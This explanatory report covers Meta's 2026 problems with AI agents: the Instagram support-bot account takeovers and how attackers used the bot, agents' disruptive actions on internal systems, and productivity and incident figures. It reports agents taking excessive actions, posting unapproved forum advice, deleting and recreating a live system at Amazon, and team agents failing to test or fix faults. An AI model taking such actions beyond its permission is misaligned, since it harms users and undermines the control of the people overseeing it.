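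This method failed against accounts with two-factor authentication, as both the hackers and Meta, in its letter, said. With that setting on, Instagram asks for a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, so a new password alone is not enough. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that the changed email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication, but this seems to confuse the code for resetting a password with the additional code at login.

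#### Was it the bot's fault?

Meta wrote in the letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the software that handled the request. Its spokesperson Andy Stone likewise told The New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots help as readily as human support staff and are as easy to trick. Criminals have long talked human staff into handing over accounts, and Goldin expects more such attacks on bots.

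The attackers in the videos hardly had to persuade the chatbot. They gave it a user name and an email address and asked it to link the two. The developer Simon Willison (2026) made this point on his blog and thought the case barely counted as an attack on the model. He objected to Meta's design, which connected the support system to a chatbot that could skip the entire recovery process.

Meta's explanation and Willison's criticism are compatible. An ordinary web form with the same bug would also have sent the reset link to the attacker, and if the system had refused unfamiliar addresses, persuading the bot would not have worked. In that sense the language model was not at fault. But Meta had chosen to let the bot start a password reset at a stranger's request, and the safety of that choice depended on a check that did not work. Saying the support tool worked "as intended" is generous, since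 it gave accounts to attackers, even if the fault was in the code behind it.

The Next Web argues that a human support employee would have asked for proof of identity before changing the address. Some employees would have been fooled or bribed, since thieves of user names have previously paid insiders at phone companies to transfer victims' numbers. Still, a support team that received thousands of requests to send reset links to unfamiliar addresses might have noticed a pattern. Meta's filing implies an average of about 460 potentially breached accounts a day over some six weeks, although the daily number was probably lower at first and much higher once the instructions spread.

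Meta has not said who or what wrote the faulty code. Agents were submitting a large share of the company's code changes by then, so either an agent or an engineer may have introduced the bug. The takeovers therefore cannot be used as an example of bad AI-written code, though they are evidence of what Meta allowed a bot to do.

#### How many accounts, and whose?

Meta told the Maine Attorney General that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them in Maine (*Data Breach Notices*, 2026). Meta presents this count as a maximum, although This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives it as "at least 20,225". According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, the company counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password somebody had reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably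 entered. Some of these users may have forgotten their password and used the bot as Meta intended.

Internal documents that The New York Times saw give a higher number. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts, that hackers breached 20,000 of these, and that they took over and changed the user names of more than 3,500 accounts. The figures are consistent if "affected" includes accounts that an attacker targeted but could not enter. Two-factor authentication would explain at least part of the gap of about 14,000, though Isaac and Tan do not break it down.

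Many of the attackers probably wanted the user names themselves. Short names from Instagram's early days, such as common first names or country names, sell as collectors' items, and the hackers boasted on Telegram of names allegedly worth more than half a million dollars. Others wanted an audience and used the account of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, to post pro-Iranian messages. Reports also list the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the home security company SimpliSafe among those affected.

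The Obama White House account, the main example in nearly every report, may not have been hacked this way. Dormant since 2017, it began showing messages that derided Donald Trump and said the White House was "under Shiite control". Meta confirmed the hack to TechCrunch but disputed that the hackers had used this method, as The Next Web notes. The hackers had a reason to claim a famous account for their trick, and Meta had a reason to deny it. An outsider cannot tell who is right without the account's login history, but the scale of the failure does not depend on the answer.

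Ordinary victims lost their accounts and possibly their privacy. An attacker who got in could access private messages, the owner's date of birth and contact details, and any linked accounts. Meta says it does not know what information, if any, the attackers looked at. The accounts had been lost through automated support, and some victims told 404 Media that they could not reach a human, so they had to rely on automated support to recover them.

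#### When it began

In a filing with Maine, Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, a little over six weeks later. The takeovers became news on 1 June, and many accounts describe them as a June incident. Isaac and Tan write that hackers discovered the bug in May, which contradicts Meta's filing. The method may have been around for several months, according to Telegram messages seen by 404 Media and cited by Tangermann. If so, attackers found the weakness soon after Meta announced the bot's wider release in March.

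Gergely Orosz counts the takeovers among the outcomes of the period in which Meta laid off and reassigned many of its engineers. Meta says the breach began more than a month before the layoffs, so it is doubtful that they caused the takeovers. A shortage of experienced staff could have delayed its discovery, but only the last 11 days of the breach came after the layoffs.

Meta discovered the problem on the same day instructions for the attack spread on Telegram. This suggests, but does not prove, that the publicity alerted the company and that its own monitoring had missed the takeovers until then.

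#### What Meta fixed

According to the letter, Meta disabled the support tool on the day it discovered the attack and removed the faulty code path. It cancelled all reset links that the tool had generated through that path. It locked the potentially affected accounts behind an additional security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. Meta promised not to restart the tool until the tool compared the email address with the account's records before any reset. It also began to review similar recovery tools on its other platforms. The Maine filing gives 19 June as the date for notifying users and records that Meta did not offer them identity theft protection.

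Stone said on Monday 1 June that Meta had fixed the problem, but on Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. The fix may have been incomplete, the new security check may have locked out rightful owners who mistook the lockout for a hack, or people may only then have noticed earlier thefts. The Telegram claims are poor evidence by themselves because they came from channels where people were selling stolen names.

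The word "disabled" is also a problem, because a reader of the letter could easily conclude that Meta had switched off more than it did. The internal documents that Isaac and Tan quote record a decision "to leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. The two versions agree if that experiment was the faulty part of the support tool, but the letter calls the tool "High Touch Support" and never mentions an experiment.

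Isaac and Tan also quote an employee who reminded colleagues that attackers always adapt and that security testing never ends. That is true in general, but it describes this case poorly, because a tester could have found the bug by asking the bot for a password reset and giving it an email address that was not on the account.

### Bad advice, excessive action and missing verification

The failures fall into three kinds, and the one on the forum involved all of them:

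| Failure | Bad advice | Excessive action | Missing verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answer, March | The technical answer was wrong | The agent posted it without approval | An employee followed it without enough checks |
| Internal systems, April | Not known | Agents took disruptive actions on a large scale | Agents had too little oversight |
| Instagram support bot, April to May | None | The bot started resets for strangers, as its design allowed | The system did not compare the email addresses |

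The forum incident was mainly a case of bad advice. The unapproved post was also an excessive action, but it would have exposed nothing if the answer had been correct, and the wrong answer could have done the same damage if the engineer had posted it by hand.

The April post describes the clearest case of excessive action at work, although the evidence for it is the thinnest. The deletion of Yue's emails was also excessive action, but it affected only one inbox. The "reliability warning signs" from March do not fit any column because they describe a worry about code, not a specific action by an agent.

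The Instagram takeovers were a case of missing verification. The bot gave no wrong information and did what Meta had built it to do for locked-out users. It caused by far the largest known harm to the public, and a more capable language model might not have prevented the error.

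## What do Meta's figures show about the agents' work?

Meta's internal figures show that its engineers and agents changed its software far more often in 2026 than a year earlier. Users got moderately more new features, and major incidents became more frequent. It isn't clear how much of this the agents caused, because no published figure separates their work from people's. The four public figures all come from Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, and Meta declined to comment on them.

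| What Meta counted | Change from a year earlier | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | Up 220% | A post by technology chief Andrew Bosworth, early June 2026 |
| User-facing changes | Up 36% | The same post |
| Major incidents | Up 40% | Internal posts; authors and dates not public |
| Staff time spent on those incidents | Up 70% | Internal posts; authors and dates not public |

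The first figure covers the software platforms that Meta's employees use every day and the infrastructure beneath them. Meta's engineers call a code change a "diff", which The Information says is reviewed and then integrated. A user-facing change reaches people on Facebook or Instagram, for example as a new or upgraded feature. Major incidents are serious technical or security failures, including service disruptions and possible data leaks.

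Retellings of the Reuters article differ on what Meta counted. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026) applies the 220% to Meta's "AI software platforms", which would be a much narrower category than the internal platforms in the other accounts. TechSpot reports a 36% rise in features, while The Next Web reports a 36% rise in changes, and one feature can take 30 changes. Tina writes that incident time rose by "as much as" 70%, so that figure may be an upper limit.

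### Working from a base of 100

An increase of 220% means that the number of code changes more than tripled. If Meta had 100 of everything in the earlier year, it then had 320 code changes, 136 user-facing changes, 140 major incidents and 170 hours of staff time spent on them. Dividing these numbers by one another gives several ratios that Meta did not publish:

| Ratio | Calculation | Change from a year earlier |
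|---|---|---|
| Code changes per user-facing change | 320 ÷ 136 | 2.35 times as many |
| Major incidents per code change | 140 ÷ 320 | Down 56% |
| Major incidents per user-facing change | 140 ÷ 136 | Up 3% |
| Staff time per major incident | 170 ÷ 140 | Up 21% |
| Staff time on incidents per user-facing change | 170 ÷ 136 | Up 25% |

The base of 100 only serves to compare growth rates, and the real starting numbers are unknown. If Meta had made 1,000 code changes and 100 user-facing changes in the earlier year, it would have gone from ten code changes per user-facing change to about 23.5. With other starting numbers, the ratios could differ, but the second would still be 2.35 times the first.

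The 3% rise is too small to mean much. If Meta rounded the growth in incidents to the nearest ten percentage points, the true figure could be anywhere between 35% and 45%. The change in incidents per user-facing change could then be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 7% rise. The calculations also assume that all four figures compare the same months, which nobody has confirmed.

### Less reliable overall, but perhaps safer per change

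The 40% rise in major incidents could support the claim that agents made Meta less reliable, while the 56% fall in incidents per code change could support the claim that each change became safer. Both figures can be correct because the number of code changes grew faster than the number of incidents.

The total number of incidents matters to an Instagram user who can't log in or an engineer who gets called at night. An executive considering whether to let agents make another 1,000 code changes needs the rate of incidents per change, because it helps to predict how many more incidents those changes would bring. At Meta, 220 additional changes came with 40 additional incidents, whereas the first 100 changes had come with 100.

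But the improvement disappears when measured against new features, which are the purpose of the code. For each user-facing change, there were about as many incidents as before, and staff spent 25% more time on repairs. Cornelißen therefore argues that companies should measure output and results separately, since anyone looking only at the number of code changes would have seen a great success. He also wants companies to include the time spent on incidents when they calculate what they gain from AI.

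That is good advice for calculating costs, but it would be wrong to subtract the extra repair time from the 36%, because that figure already reflects the lost hours. Meta's staff delivered the additional user-facing changes in a year when they were also spending more time on incidents. How many hours they lost depends on how much of their time incidents took up in the earlier year. If it was 5%, a 70% rise would bring it to 8.5%, a small loss, but if it was 20%, the same rise would bring it to 34%, about a third of the working week.

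### What the counts leave out

The 220% covers internal platforms and infrastructure. Much of that work, such as making a database faster, would never reach users as a feature. Several writers have nevertheless treated the ratio of 2.35 as a measure of waste. Tina concludes that most of the code AI wrote was noise. Cornelißen writes more cautiously that the code that did not reach users got stuck somewhere between them and the engineers. Both assume that the additional changes were supposed to reach users as features.

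Meta (2026) gives an example of such work in an April post on its engineering blog, which describes agents that look for ways to save computing capacity and write the necessary code for a person to review. Automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes. According to the post, the programme that uses these agents has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power. This is Meta's own account of its success, and Meta doesn't say how much of the power it would have saved without agents. Still, a change that cuts the electricity bill would add to the 220% and not to the 36%. Other infrastructure work might make features easier to build a year later, and would look wasteful until then.

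The two counts may also cover different code. If the user-facing changes are mostly to the apps, and the others mostly to internal systems, the ratio compares two parts of the company that grew at different speeds. This also affects the apparent gain in safety, because the incidents seem to come from all of Meta, while the 220% increase covers only part of its code. If internal systems accounted for half of all code changes in the earlier year, and the other half grew by 36%, total code changes would have risen by 128%, and incidents per change would have fallen by 39% instead of 56%.

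Hardware failures, attacks on old weaknesses and agents that restart the wrong servers can all cause incidents without any code change. Suppose that code changes caused 50 of the 100 incidents in the earlier year, and that the number of other incidents stayed the same. Code changes would then have caused 90 of the 140 incidents a year later. That is a rise of 80%, but the rate per change would still have fallen by 44%. If code changes had caused only ten of the first 100, they would have caused 50 of the 140, and the rate per change would have risen by about 56%. The rate would have stayed the same if they had caused roughly 18 of the first 100. Google's engineers wrote in their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that about 70% of outages came from changes to a live system, so code changes probably caused more than 18% of Meta's incidents in the earlier year. It is therefore plausible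 that the average change became safer, though the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

A lower rate of incidents per change does not necessarily mean better code. Splitting one 500-line change into ten would cut the number of incidents per change by 90% without making the code any safer. Meta also gave its staff reasons to submit more changes. It asked for weekly changes made with MetaCode and, according to Gergely Orosz's newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, tracked the use of AI tokens in performance reviews. People who know that their employer is counting may give an agent small jobs they would otherwise have left undone.

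Meta's rules for accepting changes can have a similar effect. Some teams used to freeze large parts of their code in sensitive periods such as the Thanksgiving shopping week, when an outage is especially expensive. Meta says its Diff Risk Score tool now lets developers submit lower-risk changes at those times. More low-risk changes raise the number of changes and lower their average risk, whether people or agents write them. Nobody has published how much this contributed to the 220%.

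### Whose changes were they?

The Next Web writes that Meta's data showed agents "producing volume rather than value", and TechSpot introduces the same data as a sharp increase in AI-assisted code. But both then report Bosworth's figure as a count of code changes, without mentioning who or what made them. That count would include changes that an agent wrote entirely, changes that an engineer wrote with an AI tool completing the lines, and changes that an engineer wrote alone.

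Agents alone probably do not account for the increase. If the 50% share reported for DevMate's agents applied to the internal systems in Bosworth's count, agents and people would each have submitted 160 of the 320 changes. For people, that would be at least 60% more than in the earlier year, presumably because AI tools helped them too. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the 50% comes from a favourable source and may not refer to the same months.

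The incident figures also don't establish that agents caused the 40% rise. Tina writes that disruptive actions by agents led to it, but the other accounts report both without connecting them. An increase in code from any source could have caused some of the incidents. The layoffs and transfers in May could also have slowed repairs, if the figures cover that period.

Engineers at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, had become more productive with AI. But in early 2026 the company had also moved them toward new projects where AI helps most, hired more engineers and invested in its internal platform. Honeycomb therefore warns that anyone who credits such a gain to a single factor, itself included, is overstating the case. Meta changed at least as much at once, and the same caution applies to blaming one factor for a loss.

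### Studies of AI coding at other companies

Other researchers have also found more code and modest gains, but they disagree about whether each change becomes safer. The closest parallel to Meta's figures is *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) by Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work. It used data from the development systems of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams to compare teams that used AI a lot with teams that used it little. Developers in the heavy-use teams completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, most companies' term for proposed code changes. The average pull request was 154% larger, reviews took 91% longer, and there were 9% more bugs per developer. Faros found no significant link between AI use and better results for a company as a whole.

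In Faros's data, developers on teams that used AI heavily merged about 1.6 times as many pull requests per completed task (198 ÷ 121). Bugs per developer rose, but bugs per pull request fell by about 45% (109 ÷ 198). So the total can rise while the rate falls outside Meta too, if the two Faros figures describe roughly the same developers. The larger pull requests suggest that Meta's 220% could understate how much more code it was producing, although nobody knows whether changes at Meta also grew. Faros did not assign AI to teams at random, so better or busier teams may have adopted it first.

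For its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Google's research programme DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world, 90% of whom used AI at work. Respondents who used AI more tended to report that their teams delivered software faster but less stably. DORA's measure of instability includes the share of releases that go wrong and need immediate repair. By contrast, the nearest equivalent rate at Meta appears to have fallen by 56%.

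Both results could be right. Meta's count includes only major incidents, while DORA's respondents also reported failures that a team can fix within a few hours, and small failures can become more common while serious ones become rarer per change. DORA also relies on what people say about their own teams, and developers can be badly wrong about how AI affects their work.

The best evidence of that comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well and randomly decided, for each of 246 real tasks, whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Random assignment makes this design stronger than the other two, but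 the sample was small, the tools were from early 2025, and the study measured time rather than incidents.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported early results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although in both groups the margin of error included no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The first study is therefore a poor guide to the agents Meta was using in 2026, but it is still a good reason not to judge those agents by how productive Meta's engineers say they feel.

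### Which data would settle it?

The most useful missing number is how many incidents Meta has traced to agents' changes. If agents made half of all changes but caused 70% of the incidents that came from changes, an agent's change would be about 2.3 times as likely to cause an incident as a person's. That comparison could mislead if agents had harder jobs or worked on more fragile systems. A fair test would compare changes of similar size to the same system made by agents, by engineers who used AI, and by engineers who did not. Actions that agents take on running systems would need a separate count, and monthly figures would show whether incidents were already rising before the layoffs.

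Meta probably has much of this data. Its target for "agent-assisted" changes in the central product teams makes little sense unless someone can count them, although the machine-learning organisation was not tracking its own target. A tool that scores the risk of a change presumably also needs records of which earlier changes caused trouble. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Amazon's retail organisation had a sharp rise in outages caused by its own AI agents and now requires a senior colleague to sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. Amazon must have investigated the outages to attribute them to agents.

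Meta has also published a comparison of AI with people for another task, content moderation. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that in Meta's tests, its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans. An employee objected that automated systems work faster than people and can therefore make mistakes on a larger scale. Here, too, both sides may be right. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, the AI would make more mistakes in total than the human moderators once it made about 15% more decisions than they did. Meta has published no such error rate for its coding agents.

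## Were the agents at fault, or the way Meta used them?

The agents made mistakes that a careful engineer would probably have avoided, but the way Meta used them explains more of the damage. In each of the known failures, a check that could have prevented the harm was missing or did not work. The layoffs of 20 May cannot have caused the failures of March and April or the start of the Instagram takeovers, because all of these came earlier. But a shortage of experienced staff may have helped the takeovers go unnoticed for six weeks.

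### Did the agents judge badly?

Meta's own engineers doubt agents' judgement. In a June article on its engineering conference's website, Meta (2026) wrote that agents' ability to consider work culture, risk and consequences is "limited at best".

One way to apply that general statement to a particular failure is to ask whether the damage would still have been likely if a competent employee had had the agent's permissions and instructions. Meta's infrastructure engineers wrote that humans were unlikely to take the disruptive actions seen in April. On the forum, a person might well have given the same wrong advice, as Meta's spokesperson argued, but would probably not have published an answer meant for one colleague. In the Instagram case, the faulty email check could have misled a human support worker too, so the takeovers are weak evidence about the bot's judgement.

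A company can still be at fault for deploying an agent with poor judgement. Most people would blame a manager for what follows if he let a trainee restart every server in a data centre, knowing that the trainee couldn't tell a safe command from a dangerous one. Meta published its engineers' verdict only in June, after the failures, but its infrastructure teams had been warning colleagues since March.

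### Did people check too little?

Agents can write code faster than people can read it. A team of ten engineers that received 100 code changes a week and spent half an hour reviewing each one would need 50 hours, or five per engineer. If the number of changes rose to 320, in line with the growth Meta measured in its internal systems, reviews of the same length would take 160 hours, or 16 per engineer. If three engineers then left, the other seven would need almost 23 hours each, more than half of a normal working week. If they kept to five hours each, they would have less than seven minutes per change.

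Each review may also get harder, because the reviewer may be the first person who tries to understand the agent's code. A colleague who wrote the code would already have thought the change through, and the reviewer could ask them why a line is there.

A team can avoid the queue by having another AI system do the review. In a June article based on conversations with Meta engineers, Orosz reports that changes written by AI and reviewed only by AI were very common across the company's code for two months. This saves time, but the second system may miss the same problem as the first, especially if spotting it requires knowledge that only the team's engineers have.

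Meta's engineers also had reasons not to slow down. Their token counts mattered in performance reviews, so some began using AI tools just to raise their numbers. Reading someone else's change does little to raise a token count. In Orosz's view, writing code by hand had become a bigger risk to an engineer's job than causing an outage through careless review.

More time for code review would not have prevented the forum incident, because the employee followed written advice even though it was labeled as coming from a bot.

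Experience may partly explain why employees followed an agent's advice without checking it. Suppose an agent's answers are right 19 times out of 20. An employee who follows 13 of them has about an even chance of never having seen a wrong one, and will probably have stopped checking by then. The 14th answer has the same label whether it is right or wrong. Testing it could also take as long as working out the solution alone, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Meta was urging its staff to use AI more at the time, so they were unlikely to see a note that a bot had written something as a warning. A list of what the agent had not tested, or of the systems its advice would affect, might have been more useful.

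Too little checking could explain every one of the failures. That alone is weak evidence, because after almost any accident somebody can name a check that would have prevented it. The explanation is more convincing at Meta because the April post already contained complaints about insufficient oversight while the agents were still causing trouble.

### Had Meta lost the people who knew its systems?

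Gergely Orosz argues that teams of three to five people have drawbacks that Meta's executives overlooked. He accepts that a small team needs less coordination and makes decisions faster. A team of four has six pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a team of 15 has 105. He thinks such a small team can work if its members are very senior, have sound judgement and know their product extremely well. His newsletter mentions a startup with 70 engineers that puts one engineer on each project and is happy with the results.

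His main worry is that teams lose domain knowledge, meaning how a particular system works and why somebody built it that way, when the people who have it leave. This may be a bigger problem at Meta than elsewhere, because when Orosz studied the company's engineering culture in 2022, he found little documentation, few automated tests and hardly any comments in the code. An agent can only read what somebody has written down. If only one engineer knows that an old file still matters, and Meta moves that engineer to another unit, neither the remaining staff nor the agent can find that out before deleting the file.

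Small teams also have little cover for absences. If three people are away at the same time, a team of 15 still has 12 at work, but a team of five has only two. Orosz adds that people on small teams have almost no time for new ideas, and that younger engineers there have fewer colleagues to learn from.

The burden is easiest to calculate for on-call duty, for which Orosz wants at least six engineers. With week-long shifts, each engineer is on call for just under nine weeks a year on a rota of six, and 13 weeks on a rota of four. When one of the four goes on holiday, the others are on call every third week, and if another falls ill, the remaining two alternate weeks.

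Orosz also wants the engineer on call to concentrate on alerts and keeping systems stable. Cutting a team from six people to four, a reduction of a third, then leaves three people for other work instead of five, a reduction of 40%. If the time spent on incidents also rises by 70%, as it did across Meta, each of the four spends about two and a half times as long on incidents as each of the six did.

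A pod of four may have fewer than four people for the on-call rota, because some of its builders may be designers or product managers by training. If neighbouring pods shared a rota of 12 engineers, each engineer would be on call only about four weeks a year, but would often have to repair systems that another pod had built, so the problem of domain knowledge would return. Agents could do some of the repairs, and Meta was working on that, but somebody would still have to step in when an agent made things worse.

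### What the dates rule out

These are good arguments against very small teams, but they explain Meta's failures only if the people left before the failures happened. The layoffs came on 20 May. The transfers began earlier, but sources differ on when.

Meta set up Applied AI Engineering in early March, and CIO Insider's *Meta Forms New AI Engineering Team* (2026) covered the plan on 4 March. Maher Saba, the unit's head, first asked for volunteers. In the week of 9 April, Meta began telling selected engineers that they had to move, according to Reuters' *Meta transfers top engineers into new AI tooling team* (2026). Saba wrote that Meta was sending its "strongest talent", so a team that lost 30% of its engineers probably lost more than 30% of its knowledge.

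Orosz places the start of the forced transfers in late April. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report in which five employees said that Meta began enlisting hundreds of people in May. A memo on 18 May announced the reassignment of 7,000 workers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). All these dates can be right if Meta moved people in batches.

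| Date in 2026 | Staff changes | Failures and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| March | Saba asks for volunteers | Reliability warnings; wrong answer on the forum |
| Week of 9 April | First compulsory notices | |
| April, exact day unknown | | Post about agents' disruptive actions |
| 17 April | | Instagram breach begins, according to Meta's filing |
| Late April | Forced transfers from product teams, according to Orosz | |
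| 18 to 20 May | Memo on 7,000 transfers, then layoffs | |
| 31 May | | Meta discovers the Instagram breach |

The March failures happened before any known compulsory transfer. A few volunteers may already have left their teams, but the new unit was only a week or two old when the agent answered the forum question, and no source mentions a missing expert.

It is harder to tell whether the transfers contributed to the problems described in the April post. If the engineers wrote it at the end of the month, some teams may already have lost people who would have supervised the agents. But the agents must have acted before anybody complained about them, so the transfers had little time to have an effect. The lack of oversight could just as well have come from a decision to let the agents run alone.

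Orosz blames the Instagram takeovers on lost staff. He writes that Instagram's Trust and Safety team lost around 50% of its people, including some of the most senior, to layoffs and AI training work, and that some infrastructure teams lost 30 to 50%. These losses are larger than the 30 to 40% in his later article on Project OT. The 50% figure is the highest anyone has published for an actual cut at Meta, but it is still below 60%, and no source says that agents took over the missing people's work.

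Orosz concludes that AI-written code, AI-only review and weakened security teams together caused the breach. His evidence about the code is thin, because he writes only that the faulty change "looked like" one that no person had reviewed. The timing is also a problem. If attackers were using the bug on 17 April, the date Meta gave the Maine Attorney General, they were doing so about a week after the first compulsory notices and before the transfers he describes. For his account to hold, Meta would have had to lose the right reviewers and release the faulty code within days.

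Staff losses are a better explanation for how long the breach lasted, because the team that would normally watch for such attacks was losing people during much of the time before Meta discovered it. But the team might have missed the attack even without the cuts. Two days after his first article, Gergely Orosz reported that Meta's Integrity teams, which deal with abuse of its platforms, were already stretched before them.

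Later failures could fit the staffing explanation better. Facebook and Instagram had a full outage in mid-June, after the layoffs, but Gergely Orosz gives no cause for it. Meta may also have lost more experienced engineers in the wave of resignations Orosz describes, though too late to explain the spring failures.

### How Amazon explained a similar failure

Amazon has had a similar argument over the 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was involved. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the four, who said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

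Amazon publicly blamed user error, not AI, saying that somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that determines what a user or program may do. It wrote that the interruption affected one service, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It added that the same thing could have happened with any other tool, or by hand. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made this error, but points out that in this case an AI agent made it.

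The two sides disagree more about what counts as the cause than about what happened. Both agree that an AI tool was involved, and Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. Meta took a similar position in its letter about the Instagram breach, where it also blamed the software around the AI tool.

Amazon's remedy suggests that permissions were only part of the problem. Correcting the role would have fixed those, but Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. Requiring a second person addresses a lack of checking, and would help whether an engineer or an agent made the mistake.

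A person could have made the same mistake, but that does little to show whether the agents were at fault. It would be better to compare how often people and agents make such mistakes when they have the same permissions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools, but its reply included no figures.

### Does an agent behave worse in a team?

Bad judgement and bad organisation may be hard to separate, because the same AI model can behave differently depending on how people divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, in which every agent ran on the same model as the single agent.

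In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget was only enough to treat 14 of the 100 test patients, half of the 28 who had sepsis. According to the task description, a missed case was fatal, so the agents had to choose between exceeding the budget and letting patients die.

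Using a more capable model does not reliably prevent teams of agents from doing worse than single agents. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models in the study, but its teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than its single agents' programs, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

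The researchers used another AI model to read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program and notice that it missed patients. When they noticed, they were less likely to try to fix the fault, often because it lay outside their assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on this task. The connection was weaker for the news recommender.

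Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Teams at Meta that let one AI system approve another's code may therefore still miss such problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any part of it.

There are good reasons not to apply the numbers to Meta. The teams contained no people, all the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers had deliberately made the goals of both programming tasks incompatible. The agents wrote programs and consulting proposals rather than operating a company's live systems. In a mixed team, a person might notice a problem that the agents ignored, or might assume the agents had already tested everything.

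The general mechanism is more likely to apply here, because psychologists first described it in humans. Srinivasan and colleagues cite John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 study of how bystanders behave in emergencies. On Meta's forum, the employee who followed the advice may similarly have assumed that the colleague who consulted the agent had read its answer first, although nobody has reported what either of them thought.

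If the mechanism applies to pods, adding another reviewer may help less than giving one person responsibility for the whole system and the power to stop a change. Meta's pod leads had no formal authority, and no source describes anyone in a pod who had the safety lead's job.

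## Did the agents' errors lead Zuckerberg to cancel the second wave?

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course, and Meta has not explained it. The agents' errors may have contributed, because engineers were warning colleagues about them in March and April, but no source links those warnings to the decision. Employees' anger is better documented, and it was visible in Meta's offices a week before he acted. Reuters also reports that internal data already suggested disappointing productivity gains, a separate problem from the errors.

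### The decision of 19 May

TechSpot reports that Zuckerberg met senior executives and halted planning for the second wave a few hours before the layoffs began. The layoff of about 10% of the workforce went ahead the next morning. Nobody has published a list of those at the meeting or an account of what they said. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* relies on one internal document as its source for the cancellation.

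Employees heard only part of this. *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (Paul, 2026) quotes a memo that Zuckerberg sent on the day of the layoffs, in which he wrote, "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". He also conceded that Meta had not communicated as clearly as it aspired to. The published passages give no reason for the statement about layoffs. Employees replied by quoting the words "company-wide" and "expect", and one wrote that things sometimes go "unexpectedly".

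In its August investigation, Reuters mentions three circumstances alongside the decision: employees were in open revolt, internal data suggested that agents were not delivering the hoped-for gains, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending on AI. Reuters introduces them with "By then", which is a claim about timing rather than cause.

Many summaries turned Reuters' account into a claim about why Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave. Slashdot writes that the revolt and the disappointing gains led him to scrap it. The headline of People Matters' *Meta layoffs* says he stopped it "after AI underperformed", and Engadget describes the plan's problem as "the AI wasn't good enough". The Next Web writes that Meta gave up the most aggressive part "when the technology did not deliver", but adds further down that Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind.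 These writers may have guessed correctly, but they had no more evidence than Reuters.

### What happened before the decision, and what came later?

An event can only have influenced Zuckerberg on 19 May if he could have known about it by then. That excludes several of the facts that people most often cite to explain the decision:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Possible cause it concerns |
|---|---|---|
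| March | An agent's wrong answer on a forum leads to a data exposure; infrastructure teams report warning signs | Errors |
| 13 March | Reuters reports plans to cut 20% or more of the workforce | Staff revolt |
| April | An internal post describes disruptive actions by agents | Errors |
| 17 April | Reuters reports the date of the first wave and plans for more cuts later in the year | Staff revolt |
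| Week of 20 April | Employees object to the recording of their clicks and keystrokes; Meta confirms the 10% cut | Staff revolt |
| 12 May | Employees distribute flyers against the recording | Staff revolt |
| 19 May | Zuckerberg halts planning for November | |
| 31 May | Meta discovers the Instagram takeovers | Errors |
| Early June | Bosworth posts the code figures | Productivity |
| June | Meta pauses the recording | Staff revolt |
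| July | Zuckerberg says agents have progressed more slowly than expected | Productivity |
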